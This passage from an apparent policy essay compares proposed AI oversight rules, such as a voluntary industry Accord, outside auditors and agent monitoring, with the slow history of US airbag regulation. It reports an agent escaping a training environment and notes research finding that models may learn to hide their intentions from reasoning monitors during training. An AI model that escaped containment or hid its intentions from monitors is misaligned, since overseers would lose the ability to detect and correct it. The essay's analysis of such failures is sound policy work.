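| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for introducing technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards, set internally, for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

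The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That aim fits the year's incidents well, and four months from signature to minimum standards is much faster than Standard 208.

The details are weaker. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. The companies also have to hire them a month before they need to have any minimum standards for an auditor to check. Each company sets its own standards, so the six companies could end up with six different ones. Each also hires its own auditor, although the California experts treat payment by the developer as a reason to question an evaluator's independence.

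The closest airbag precedent is the set of agreements that William Coleman negotiated in January 1977, which collapsed within months. If a company left the Accord, or a president lost interest in it, a court would have no rule to restore. Support may not be very stable either. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force in charge has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet.

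The Accord could still have some legal effect. A person suing a developer could cite the promised controls as evidence of what a careful company does, and the developer could hardly claim that a voluntary promise preempts state law.

A formal rule would be stronger, but a court may protect it less than people expect. The Supreme Court ruled in State Farm's case 20 months after the rescission, and carmakers didn't have to put passive restraints in a tenth of their cars until more than three years after that.

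### What would a detachable belt look like?

Standard 208 let carmakers comply with a $40 belt that people could unhook, although its supporters mainly wanted airbags. The crash test measured how well the belt worked when fastened, and carmakers did not have to show that people would keep it fastened.

The nearest AI equivalent of the belt is probably a misuse filter. Anthropic's later classifiers, which block dangerous requests from users, need far less extra computing than OpenAI's monitoring of its own models' behaviour. Such a filter is useful, as the belt was, but if a rule required only "automated monitoring", a developer could comply by installing one and never check whether its own agents were misbehaving.

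Human approval is another candidate. Stanovsky and colleagues want the law to require a person's involvement wherever AI makes high-risk decisions, but they worry that the person could become a "rubber stamp". That could easily happen. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, a reviewer working eight hours has less than three seconds for each, and the company could still truthfully report that a person had approved them all.

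Kaplan fears a related substitution. If developers agree to limit only pretraining, he argues, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model behave in ways nobody intended. His company, Anthropic, has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but Kaplan is also admitting a problem with its own training.

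Cheap substitutes did some good in the airbag case. Most drivers who had automatic belts in 1987 wore them, and the rule narrowed the price gap between an airbag and the alternative. A weak AI rule might work the same way, since a developer that already had to pay for human reviewers might find a good automated monitor cheap by comparison. This would work only if regulators checked how the substitute performed in daily use, as NHTSA did when it sent people to look inside cars.

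### Can a company sell oversight?

Chrysler could advertise airbags in 1988 because buyers knew whether a car had one. Crash survivors soon appeared on television. Buyers of AI can't see how a developer monitors its models, and a monitor that works well may prevent the event that would have made the news.

Developers publish some information, but in a 2024 transparency index that the California experts cite, major developers averaged only 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost", but customers cannot check how large that cost was.

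An auditor could make oversight more visible, perhaps with a published rating. But an airbag protects the person who buys it, while much of AI oversight protects everyone else, and a rating would not change that. The California experts observe that people can't opt out of AI's effects on society. Someone who buys only from the most careful developer is still exposed to mistakes by the least careful one. Businesses will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay for one that doesn't attack other companies.

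Competition has already prompted one small disclosure by an AI developer, though buyers had little to do with it. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting that disadvantage and quotes Daniel Kokotajlo's comment that it had shared "More than Anthropic did!" Less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was "responding in kind". A company that discloses first can evidently get its competitors to follow quickly when experts are watching. But the figures were about how capable the models were, and publishing them cost far less than putting an airbag in every car.

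### Is a delay of a few years too long?

Carmakers shelved airbags for most of a decade after 1976, but the technology spread quickly once conditions changed. On a hopeful reading, debate and other oversight methods that AI developers barely use today might also spread quickly after a serious accident or a new law.

Some evidence from AI supports this. OpenAI widened its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, which it could do because it already had monitors. Software also spreads faster than hardware. Airbags took many years to reach most cars on the road because people keep their old cars. A developer can add a new monitor to all the models it hosts almost at once, though not to models people have already downloaded.

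One reason for pessimism is the speed of AI progress. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If that pace held for the 20 months State Farm needed to win its case, the loss, measured as log-perplexity, would fall by about 0.26, roughly three times as much as it did in those four years. Loss is an imperfect guide to capability, as Kaplan's figures show, but improvements in reinforcement learning add to the gains from pretraining.

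Airbags also stayed useful during the delay, because people's bodies and the physics of a 30 mph crash were the same in 1990 as in 1976. But the AI systems that oversight methods have to control keep changing. Debate and similar methods have worked less well as the gap between overseer and system grew, and OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A method that developers set aside in 2026 may therefore no longer work when they want it in 2029.

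And the harm from late airbags, terrible as it was, came one crash at a time, so the country could learn from it and change course. Some AI failures might not allow that. Suppose that, without better oversight, the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1 percent in the first year. (The number is only an illustration.) The chance that one happens during the delay then depends heavily on whether the danger grows:

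| Length of delay | If the yearly chance stays at 1% | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 3% |
| 5 years | 5% | 28% |
| 25 years | 22% | Certain |

The two assumptions give similar answers for a two-year delay but very different answers for a five-year delay. So people who agree about today's risk can still reasonably disagree about whether a delay of a few years matters.

The hopeful reading seems right for monitors that already exist, since developers can extend them in weeks. It's much less convincing for methods that still need years of research, which wouldn't be ready soon after an accident. The hopeful reading also assumes that a recoverable accident comes first. The Hugging Face attack was recoverable, but nothing guarantees that the next accident will be as mild.

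### Requiring a method too early

Even if time is short, early passenger airbags are a reason to be careful about requiring whatever oversight methods exist now. The federal test encouraged manufacturers to build bags powerful enough to kill children.

An AI rule could go wrong in a similar way. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour, so a regulator might well order developers to train models until their reasoning shows no bad intentions. But the California experts cite OpenAI research that found models may learn to hide their intentions when developers use this monitoring during training. The model would then pass the test while becoming harder to oversee.

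Waiting for a perfect method would also be a mistake, as it was with airbags. Requiring airbags only for drivers would have been a good compromise. A similar rule for AI might require developers to monitor what their agents do, which OpenAI already does at a known cost, and leave out debate and the training of written reasoning for now. Larsen and colleagues likewise expect the first version of perplexity limits to have flaws, but they would adopt it anyway as a baseline that people can keep amending.
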